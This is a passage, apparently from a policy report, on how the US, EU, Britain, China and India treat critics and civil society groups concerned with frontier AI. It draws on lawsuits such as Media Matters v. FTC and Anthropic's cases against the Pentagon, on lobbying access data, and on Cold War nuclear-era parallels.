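Media Matters is a left-leaning nonprofit that criticizes conservative media and has published research about advertising on Musk's X. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The demand covered most of what a research organization produces. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025), the FTC wanted the group's budgets, every study it had made of digital advertising and the code needed to replicate those studies.

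Media Matters sued in June, relying heavily on officials' public statements as evidence of motive. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and others had spoken of "progressives" and "leftists" silencing conservatives. In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing the demand, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October, an appeals panel voted 2–1 to leave her order in force. The majority stressed the "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", as quoted in MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*, while the dissenting judge found the evidence of retaliation "sparse".

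Courts normally make the target of such a demand wait to challenge it until the agency tries to enforce it. The FTC warned that earlier lawsuits could obstruct investigations, which is a reasonable concern because an agency often needs documents to find out whether anyone broke the law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which won the 2021 donor case, called it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block a demand this early.

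The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker records that the FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The agency also asked to drop its appeal. Media Matters initially opposed this, accusing the agency of trying to avoid an adverse ruling. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that on May 1 the group was still arguing that the First Choice decision supported its victory. If the appeal ends without a ruling, the group will have escaped the demand, but other nonprofits in Washington will have a less authoritative precedent to cite.

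An outside evaluator would have a weaker case than Media Matters if the FTC asked only for records of a particular AI incident and no official had attacked the evaluator. Its case would be much closer to Media Matters' if the FTC demanded all of its research after officials had made a series of hostile statements about it.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic is a company with government contracts, so its dispute with the Pentagon differs from one involving an advocacy group. It had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive publicly defended the refusal. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop all business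 with it. He also accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. A four-page Pentagon memo, the entire justification for the designation, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press.

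The government argued that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the company received high-level security clearances. Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. One day after the formal designation, an under secretary wrote that a deal was "very close". These actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

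The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on September 25, two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

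The two rulings are partly compatible. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires a risk from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The California case also dealt with much broader measures. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it is a poor explanation for forbidding a contractor to use Claude in unrelated private work. Even so, the courts clearly disagreed on what the quarrel was about.

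Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. While that request is pending, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and contract work.

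### What carries over to a nonprofit

Much of Lin's reasoning would apply to a nonprofit. She treated the fact that the penalty went much further than its stated purpose as a reason to doubt that purpose, and she required the government to prove what it would have done without the speech. If the Treasury said it was worried about one grant but froze all of a charity's accounts, the charity could make the same arguments.

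The parts about contracts mostly wouldn't apply to AI campaigns. The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, and courts then weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond a customer's decision, and that Anthropic would win even under this looser test. Most AI campaigns sell nothing to the government, so officials couldn't claim that freedom or say that the group had refused a contract term. But METR works with government bodies, so the looser test might apply if an agency ended a research agreement with it after a critical report.

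A campaign could therefore have a stronger legal argument than Anthropic but weaker evidence. Trump and Hegseth published their reasons, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company. An official who quietly sends a charity's name to another agency leaves much less evidence for a judge to review.

### The visa bans of December 2025

On December 23, 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The Saudi Gazette (2025) reported that the department accused them of working to censor speech or of burdening American technology companies with regulation. Imran Ahmed, a British citizen who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was the only one believed to be in the United States, where he is a permanent resident with an American wife and child. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the presence of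 the five could have serious foreign policy consequences.

Ahmed sued the next day. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that he accused the government of using immigration law to punish his research and advocacy. On December 25, Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred officials from detaining him while the case went forward, but did not decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment.

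Any country may decide which foreigners to admit, and the government has a legitimate interest in stopping foreign efforts to pressure American companies. But the deportation law that officials used against Ahmed protects beliefs and statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the secretary of state personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

People outside the United States have much less protection. In 1972 the Supreme Court let officials refuse a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, because officials had given a legitimate reason. A European researcher who lobbies for strict AI rules could face the same accusation as Breton. If she lived in Berlin and only wanted to attend a conference in San Francisco, she would have a far weaker case than Ahmed.

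### An invented tax case

Suppose a White House adviser names a pause campaign in Oregon in a post, calls it a threat to American industry and asks why it pays no tax. A month later the IRS opens an examination of the charity. The charity can easily prove that its reports and lawful campaigning are protected. To show that the examination would deter an ordinary speaker, it should keep its legal bills and any emails from donors who have stopped giving. Motive depends mainly on documents that the government holds:

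| Document | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The IRS record of when and how it selected the charity | Whether the choice came before the post or followed a routine formula |
| Messages between the adviser's office, the Treasury and the IRS | Whether the adviser asked for the examination |
| Any complaint or referral | Whether somebody else prompted it, and why |
| Records on similar charities | Whether the IRS examined groups with other views for the same reason |

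If the IRS selected the charity two weeks before the post, the claim fails. It would probably also fail if the IRS used a neutral formula to select the charity, even if the adviser was pleased with the result. If an aide had phoned an IRS manager about the charity, the claim would be strong, and the call itself might be a crime.

A case would be less clear if an IRS employee saw the post, looked up the charity's return and noticed unusually high lobbying expenses. The post would have prompted the examination, but the IRS could argue that it would have examined any charity with those expenses. To rebut this, the charity would need to find others with similar expenses that the IRS did not examine, and tax privacy law makes their files hard to get.

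The post may not count for much by itself. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, the Ninth Circuit found hostile remarks in talking points insufficient because the order they accompanied had a legitimate national security basis. Lin distinguished that case from Anthropic's, where the challenged orders themselves contained the hostile language. An IRS letter would almost certainly not contain such language.

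A charity could request the government's file on it under the Freedom of Information Act, but it would probably need a judge's help to obtain messages between officials. Judges generally give that help only after a plaintiff has alleged enough facts to make its claim plausible, so a charity can lose because the best evidence is in files it hasn't seen.

The charity may also have to wait to sue, because a federal law bars most suits that would interfere with tax collection. In *Bob Jones University v. Simon* (1974), the Supreme Court applied this law to a university that tried to stop the IRS from revoking its tax exemption, even though it raised constitutional claims. The charity could contest a final revocation in court. Before then, it could resist an IRS summons for its records and try to question the agents about their motives, but under *United States v. Clarke* (2014) it would need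 to point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith. The post and the one-month gap would help, but a judge might require more evidence.

### Where the courts give little help

Government monitoring is hard to challenge in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said the Army's surveillance of political activity had chilled their speech, because they couldn't show a specific harm or the threat of one. An activist who learns that a fusion center has collected her public posts would have the same problem unless she could trace a stop, an arrest or a lost job to the monitoring. First Choice was in a better position because the state had demanded something from it.

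Congressional investigators are even harder to sue. The United States Servicemen's Fund, a nonprofit that supported antiwar activity near military bases, sued over a Senate subcommittee's subpoena for its bank records, saying the subpoena would expose its donors. In 1975 the Supreme Court dismissed the suit, holding that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected the subcommittee. Someone who receives a congressional subpoena can refuse to comply and raise the First Amendment as a defense against contempt charges, but risks conviction. A bank that holds a nonprofit's records has little reason to take that risk. When a member of Congress only asks the Justice Department to investigate a group, the group usually has nothing to challenge until the department acts.

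Even groups that win may recover little. Media Matters faced the FTC's demand for almost eleven months. The Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't sue individual federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation. State officials can be liable, but many have immunity if the law was unclear when they acted. After the NRA won at the Supreme Court, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune for that reason.

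Legal fees are another problem. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wins only a temporary injunction before the case becomes moot can't recover fees under the main civil rights fee law. Courts may interpret the similar law for suits against federal agencies in the same way. If they do, an agency could investigate a small charity, lose the injunction ruling, drop the investigation and leave the charity to pay its own lawyers.

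## Practice in the European Union, Britain, China and India

Critics of frontier AI can take part in EU and British policymaking, but AI companies get much more of officials' time. In China and India, the law restricts foreign funding for civil society groups, regardless of their views on AI. This section compares all four on who has access to policymakers, who funds civil society groups, what information outsiders may obtain, and what happens to protesters.

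### The European Union's AI code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies that provide these models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards are ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Much of the Act's practical effect therefore depended on the code's contents.

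The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they began in September 2024. Gil Gasiola, in *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (2025), counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and copyright holders. Before the process ended in July 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

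The companies had better access, however. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the providers listed. The other 350 or so organizations attended working groups and crowded plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. A representative of Article 19, a free-expression group, said they could respond to speakers only with emojis.

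Civil society groups asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources are anonymous. It asked the Commission for comment and had no reply by publication. The Act offers a partial defense, because it lets the Commission's AI Office invite all providers to help draw up the code but provides only that civil society groups "may support the process". The code was also voluntary, so a text that no company would sign would have achieved little. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise.

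European businesses and academics also had restricted access to the provider workshops. A small software company with no complaint about frontier AI had no more access than a human rights group did. The restrictions put civil society groups at a disadvantage, but the Commission seems to have sorted participants by whether they built the models rather than whether they criticized them.

Among the critics, groups worried about losing human control over AI fared better than groups worried about discrimination. Loss of control stayed on the list of mandatory risks. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), participants protested that the draft had done the same to child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.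 Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, credited legislators with securing important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final code. He also said that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The Commission's choice of consultants caused a separate dispute. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. But the consultants reportedly reviewed or summarized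 participants' written comments, so their impartiality mattered most to groups with few other ways of being heard.

### Changes to the Act, grants and disclosure

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025 as part of a package to "simplify" digital law. The amendments, in force since July 2026, postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Civil society groups could respond to a public call for evidence, but they mostly opposed the package outside that process. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) called the package an unprecedented rollback of online rights.

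LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the companies' lobbying positions. Overlap alone can't show that lobbying produced the proposals, since the Commission had its own reasons, including late technical standards and worries about European competitiveness. The groups got some of what they wanted, as the amended Act bans AI tools for making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, two of the harms in the 2025 letter.

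Firmer evidence about the Commission's habits comes from three other legislative files, none about AI, that it treated as urgent. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission prepared them, because the Commission interpreted "urgency" broadly and lacked a procedure for transparent and inclusive preparation. The findings suggest that the Commission cuts corners on consultation in several fields, so special hostility to AI critics is a less likely explanation.

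The EU also pays some of the groups that lobby it. Its LIFE program gives environmental organizations operating grants, which cover running costs instead of a single project. In 2025 conservative members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of paying these groups to lobby for its own climate policies. The Commission acknowledged that some of the work programs had included undue lobbying, and the EU's auditors called information on EU funding of nonprofits opaque.

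Taxpayers can reasonably object if one EU institution pays a group to lobby another. Defenders of the grants reply that without them, small organizations can't compete with companies' lobbying budgets. The disputed contracts were with environmental groups, and there is no public record of an AI group losing EU money because of its views. Still, a rule against using operating grants for advocacy would hurt a publicly funded digital rights group more than an AI safety institute with a rich donor.

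The Act gives outsiders some new information:

- Providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model.
- They must give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, but not to the public.
- Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act creates no public register of these reports.
- Under the code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

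Officials learn much more than evaluators do, as in California. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so some outside experts have a formal role that American evaluators lack.

Finding out who influenced the rules is harder. The European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants in the code and did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down names as they appeared on the screen. Mateus Carvalho used the EU's access-to-documents law to ask which civil society groups had taken part. Two researchers sent information requests to seven European governments about their contacts with large technology companies on AI. The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?* reports that the governments disclosed very little and that some refused outright.

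Member states of the European Union set their own protest laws, which can be severe. German prosecutors, for example, have charged members of the climate group Last Generation with forming a criminal organization. No comparable case against AI protesters is on the public record.

### Whom British ministers meet

British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organizations, which makes unequal access easier to measure than in the United States. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 AI-related lobbying engagements with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. Of the 103 Scottish meetings since 2022, 63% promoted AI or its infrastructure and 9% covered its risks.

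Until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI within the British government. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings there between late 2024 and the end of 2025. It found almost nine industry voices for every non-industry one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices. ControlAI, a London-based group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, had none at the department and about one elsewhere in government.

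The authors disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. They also acknowledge that ControlAI focused on backbenchers and peers, so its low count doesn't show that ministers turned it away.

British ministers did meet some critics. According to the list from DSIT (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met the Center for AI Safety on October 7, 2025, the same day he met three AI chip companies. Five months later, David Sacks attacked Humans First, an offshoot of that American group. In October 2025, Narayan also held a roundtable on online safety with children's charities and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head soon faced a US visa ban. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, discussed AI and jobs with the Trades Union Congress.

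Companies met ministers more often than AI critics did. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reports three meetings between Anthropic and Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, in early 2025. Kyle defended his contacts with technology companies as the way to "deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back*. In the same article, the head of UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, complained that "our voice is not being heard". If the government neglects small AI firms as well as AI critics, it is probably favoring companies for their size and investment.

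Opponents of data centers had even less access. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) examined how the government created AI Growth Zones, where data centers get faster planning decisions and help with energy. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centers were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organizations and only two community groups, both after choosing the groups' areas as zones. One of the two met Kendall on the day the government announced the local zone, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* by europeanpowell, a blogger who advised on *Zoned Out*.

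UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*, citing the Guardian, reports that a government spokesperson replied that the authorities seek to work with environmental groups and communities. The meeting record contains little evidence of this at senior level. It doesn't show how many environmental groups asked for a meeting, but a government designing a policy with large effects on power and water could have invited a group itself.

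The lists also leave out special advisers. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* describes a year of information requests to confirm that Chandra, the prime minister's business adviser, had met six American companies. Downing Street called such meetings an expected part of his job. The omission can also hide meetings with critics such as ControlAI, which says it has briefed the prime minister's office.

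### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching British legislators in December 2024. It asked each one to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did this work. Nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards.

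lgonza and the co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The comparison is rough because the campaigns asked for different things, from a voter's pledge to support for a particular bill. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign won 412 parliamentary signatures and, after three and a half years, a law. ControlAI has no law yet.

ControlAI has had some influence on parliamentary business. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May. The group has also given Downing Street a full draft bill, according to its *Campaign Statement*.

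City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. His money has not stopped former ministers from joining the campaign, perhaps because it can appeal to national interest. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the campaign's leading supporter in the House of Lords, calls for heavy investment in British AI as well as guardrails. She also welcomed the new prime minister's decision to have the AI minister attend cabinet. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* identifies that minister as Narayan. The decision therefore gave more influence to the official who had met the Center for AI Safety.

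### British grants and protest law

Britain pays outside researchers to study the dangers of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million, funds work on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. An earlier program offered researchers up to £200,000 each to study how AI could harm society. British government grants generally can't pay for lobbying, so this money helps university laboratories and technical nonprofits but not campaigns like ControlAI's. A grantee might hesitate to criticize the institute, although no researcher is publicly known to have lost a grant for doing so.

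Britain's Public Order Act 2023 made "locking on" a crime, which covers people who attach themselves or an object to something in a way that could cause serious disruption. If Stop AI's members chained a door in London, as they did in San Francisco, they could be committing this offence, though they could argue that they had a reasonable excuse.

A second offense in the same law covers interference with key national infrastructure. Parliament's original list for this offense included roads, railways and power generation but not data centers. The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but that is a separate category. Ministers can add sectors to the offense by regulation. If they added data centers, blockading one would be riskier for residents worried about their water as well as for people worried about superintelligence.

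AI protesters in London have mostly stayed within the law. PauseAI held a mock trial outside DeepMind's office in June 2025, and hunger strikers sat there that September. Neither protest led to reported arrests.

### China: safety work with official approval

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organizations took effect on January 1, 2017. A foreign group that wants an office on the mainland must find an official sponsor from an approved list and register with the police. A group that only wants to run a temporary project needs a Chinese partner, which must file the plan with the authorities. The law bans foreign groups from political activity and lets the police question their staff, inspect their offices and copy their documents. Chinese groups may not take money from an overseas organization that has neither registered an office nor had a project filed.

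The Chinese government says its rules are meant to guide foreign groups' work and protect their lawful interests, and foreign charities do operate in China under them. But a sponsor takes a risk by vouching for a group, so it has little reason to accept one that wants to criticize national policy. Many domestic organizations also need a supervising body before they can register. These rules apply to every cause and predate the current dispute over AI.

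AI safety work in China can flourish if it has official support. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together leading universities and state-backed laboratories to represent the country in international discussions. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Concordia also attended the first global AI summit in Britain, so researchers outside the state can take part in high-level discussions. They typically advise on risks and standards, and none is known to campaign publicly for China to stop building frontier AI.

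Chinese regulators often invite comments on draft rules, and they softened their 2023 rules on generative AI after a round of comments. They also publish lists of AI services that have completed registration, but not the full security assessments, so outsiders can't see how the services performed in them.

Demonstrators in China need police permission, which they rarely get for protests that criticize the government. There is no public record of China punishing a group that campaigns to slow AI development. This is weak evidence that the government tolerates such groups, because people who expect punishment are unlikely to form them.

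### India and the AI summits

India controls foreign donations through the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. To accept them, a group needs registration or prior permission from the Home Ministry and must receive the money through a designated account at one bank branch in New Delhi. Amendments in 2020 banned recipients from passing foreign grants to other groups and capped administrative spending at 20% of foreign funds. The ministry can suspend or cancel a registration.

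The Indian government says its rules on foreign funding protect national security and prevent misuse of funds. Critics say officials apply them selectively. Greenpeace India lost its registration in 2015, as did the Centre for Policy Research, a leading think tank, in 2024. Neither case was about AI, and no AI safety group is publicly known to have lost a registration over its views. The ban on passing on foreign grants is still a serious obstacle for a young field, because an established institute can't share a grant with several small research teams.

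Indian officials invited public comment on their draft report on AI governance, which drew more than 2,500 submissions in 2025. Academics helped write the guidelines that followed. The Right to Information Act lets citizens request government records, though a recent amendment widened the exemption for personal information.

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, admitted roughly a hundred participants, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. More than a hundred unions, charities and academics signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity because it excluded the people AI would affect most. The organisers of the 2025 summit in Paris invited a wider range of groups and gave less attention to catastrophic risk. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its exhibition was open to the public, and nonprofits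 and universities ran many of the sessions.

Civil society as a whole thus gained more room at each summit, while groups focused on extreme risks became less central to the agenda. Those groups lost influence mostly because governments grew more interested in investment and public services. Police arrested members of the opposition Congress party's youth wing who took off their shirts in protest inside the New Delhi venue, but the protest was about a trade deal with the United States.

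### Differences in law and in practice

Suppose that an American foundation offers a local group $500,000 to campaign for slower AI development, and no government is involved:

| Where the group works | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| European Union | EU law requires no general permission, though national rules vary and lobbying the EU institutions can require an entry in a public register |
| Britain | No permission, because the foreign-influence register introduced in 2025 covers work directed by foreign states |
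| China | The foundation must register or work through an approved partner, and the ban on political activity would probably rule out the campaign |
| India | The group needs registration or prior permission, and it can't pass the money to other groups |

In China and India, the campaign would face its main legal obstacle before it had said anything about AI. In Britain, ministers meet Google more often than everyone from outside industry combined, but this is a matter of practice and no law requires it. In the EU, unequal access comes from both law and practice. The Act gave providers a special role in drafting the code, and the Commission then decided how much smaller everyone else's role would be.

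## Why governments turn against critics of a strategic technology

A government might mistreat groups that challenge frontier AI because of rivalry with another state, official secrecy, economic dependence on the industry, a violent fringe among the critics, or general hostility to its opponents. General hostility would hurt AI groups no more than it hurts the government's other critics. The other four causes come from the technology or the dispute over it, so they would leave AI groups worse off than, say, a housing charity that opposes the same president. The history of nuclear weapons is a good test because governments also considered them strategic and many of the records are now public.

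### Five causes and what each predicts

| Cause | Why officials would act | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with another state | They think any delay helps the rival | Accusations of foreign loyalty, and worse treatment for groups that want a one-sided halt than for those that want a treaty |
| Official secrecy | They need to control sensitive information | Trouble for people who know or publish technical details, whatever their views, and little trouble for people who only march |
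| Economic dependence | Growth, share prices and tax revenue rely on the industry | The worst treatment for groups that can stop construction or sales |
| A violent fringe | They fear more attacks | Measures that follow attacks and ease when the attacks stop |
| General hostility | They want to weaken anyone who opposes them | AI groups faring no worse than similar groups that oppose the government on immigration or climate |

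Officials can have several of these motives at once, or state one and act on another. Looking at how the same officials treated critics unconnected with the technology can help distinguish the motives. The American tax and terrorism investigations of 2025 and 2026 look more like general hostility to critics than a response to AI, since their known targets include immigration protesters and a civil rights group but no AI safety group. Trump's claim that the movement against data centers pleased China fits better with rivalry with China as a motive.

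### Oppenheimer and Pauling

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1949 against a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. A hearing board called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and the commission voted 4–1 the following June not to restore his clearance. The commission's majority wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion, and based its decision on his character and his Communist associations instead. Its doubts about his character had some basis, because he admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the decision, saying that the commission had broken its own rules.

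Oppenheimer lost his security clearance and his influence in government, though he kept his job running a research institute in Princeton. Policy did not shift toward his views, and the United States had already tested a hydrogen device in 1952. Secrecy made it easy for officials to exclude him, because an adviser on nuclear weapons is of little use without a clearance. But he was a government insider, so his case is more relevant to an AI tester with access to classified results than to a protest group.

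The chemist Linus Pauling spoke publicly against the hydrogen bomb in February 1950. Two years later the State Department refused him a passport for a meeting in England on the structure of proteins, where his discoveries were a main subject. According to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*, the department told him the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States". The Public Health Service had already cited "loyalty grounds" in rejecting his request for a $40,000 research grant.

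Pauling got a limited passport on the fourth try, but he still had trouble travelling. In a letter held by Oregon State University (1954), he complained that officials told him on December 31, 1953, that they would do nothing about his trip to India before January 4, two days after the start of the congress he was due to attend. They refused him again on October 1, 1954, and gave in only after he won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

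Pauling's opposition to the bomb was probably not the only reason he was refused a passport. He told the Academy of Achievement that officials had also found his anti-Communist statements too weak, although Soviet chemists were then attacking his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism. Ruth Shipley, who ran the passport office, also turned down left-wing figures whose politics went far beyond nuclear weapons, including the singer Paul Robeson and the artist Rockwell Kent, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Ruth Shipley Retires*. That pattern suggests a general hostility to left-wing politics. Kent sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the State Department had no authority to refuse people passports because of their beliefs and associations.

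### The test-ban campaign

In 1957, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began campaigning to end nuclear testing, and by mid-1958 it had about 25,000 members. On May 13, 1960, six days before SANE's New York branch was to hold a rally in Madison Square Garden, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on whether Communists were behind the event. The transcript was titled *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement*. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the inquiry, also pressed Linus Pauling to hand over the original signatures on a test-ban petition and the letters that had come with them.

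In *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, Dodd (1960) gave the government's side. He wrote that he was investigating only whether Communists had helped organize Pauling's petition against nuclear testing, not anyone's opinion of testing, and that Pauling's view was widely held and partly shared by the administration. Communists concerned him because he believed they acted on orders from a hostile government. Pauling refused to name his helpers for fear of reprisals, a fear Dodd called "preposterous".

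Dodd's suspicion had some basis. Scott (2024) writes in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)* that SANE's own inquiry found that some members had Communist affiliations, though Congress eventually cleared SANE's leaders. The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland* reported that nine chairmen of New York chapters invoked the Fifth Amendment when senators asked about Communist membership. SANE's national office then revoked the New York charters and made the groups apply for new ones. Falzone (2012) writes that many people left for more radical groups because they thought the leadership should have stood up to the senators.

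SANE lost members, sponsors and some of its unity, partly because of the investigations and partly because of how it responded to them. According to Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, the 1963 test-ban treaty also sped up the loss of members by calming the public's fear of fallout.

The treaty was also the campaign's greatest success. It banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, though not underground. President Kennedy had asked SANE's co-chair, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, to carry messages to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, describes Cousins's two long meetings with Khrushchev, in December 1962 and April 1963, and credits Cousins with a critical role in the treaty. Abrams (2000), in *Linus Pauling*, quotes the chairman of the Nobel committee suggesting that the treaty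 might not have come so soon without Pauling.

On December 11–13, 1962, the House Un-American Activities Committee held hearings on Communist infiltration of another antinuclear group, Women Strike for Peace. Congress was questioning the movement's loyalty in the same month that the president relied on one of its leaders for delicate diplomacy. Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains why legislators looked for Communists, but they had also looked for them among teachers, union members and screenwriters.

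### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as covering weapons information even when a private citizen worked it out from public sources. On March 9, after hearing both sides, Judge Warren temporarily stopped publication at the government's request (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*).

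According to *The H Bomb Case*, the ban on Morland's article in *The Progressive* lasted six months and nineteen days. Another newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information, and the Justice Department gave up a day later, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* had to pay lawyers, but it published the article in November. The secrecy law stayed in force, so Morland did not change the policy he was attacking.

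Before going to court, the government had offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data. Officials who mainly wanted to suppress an antinuclear argument would have had no reason to make that offer, so a concern for secrecy best explains their decision to sue. Officials could raise the same objection to an AI evaluator who found a reliable way to draw dangerous weapons knowledge out of a model, even if the evaluator favored faster development.

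### The Freeze movement and the Rainbow Warrior

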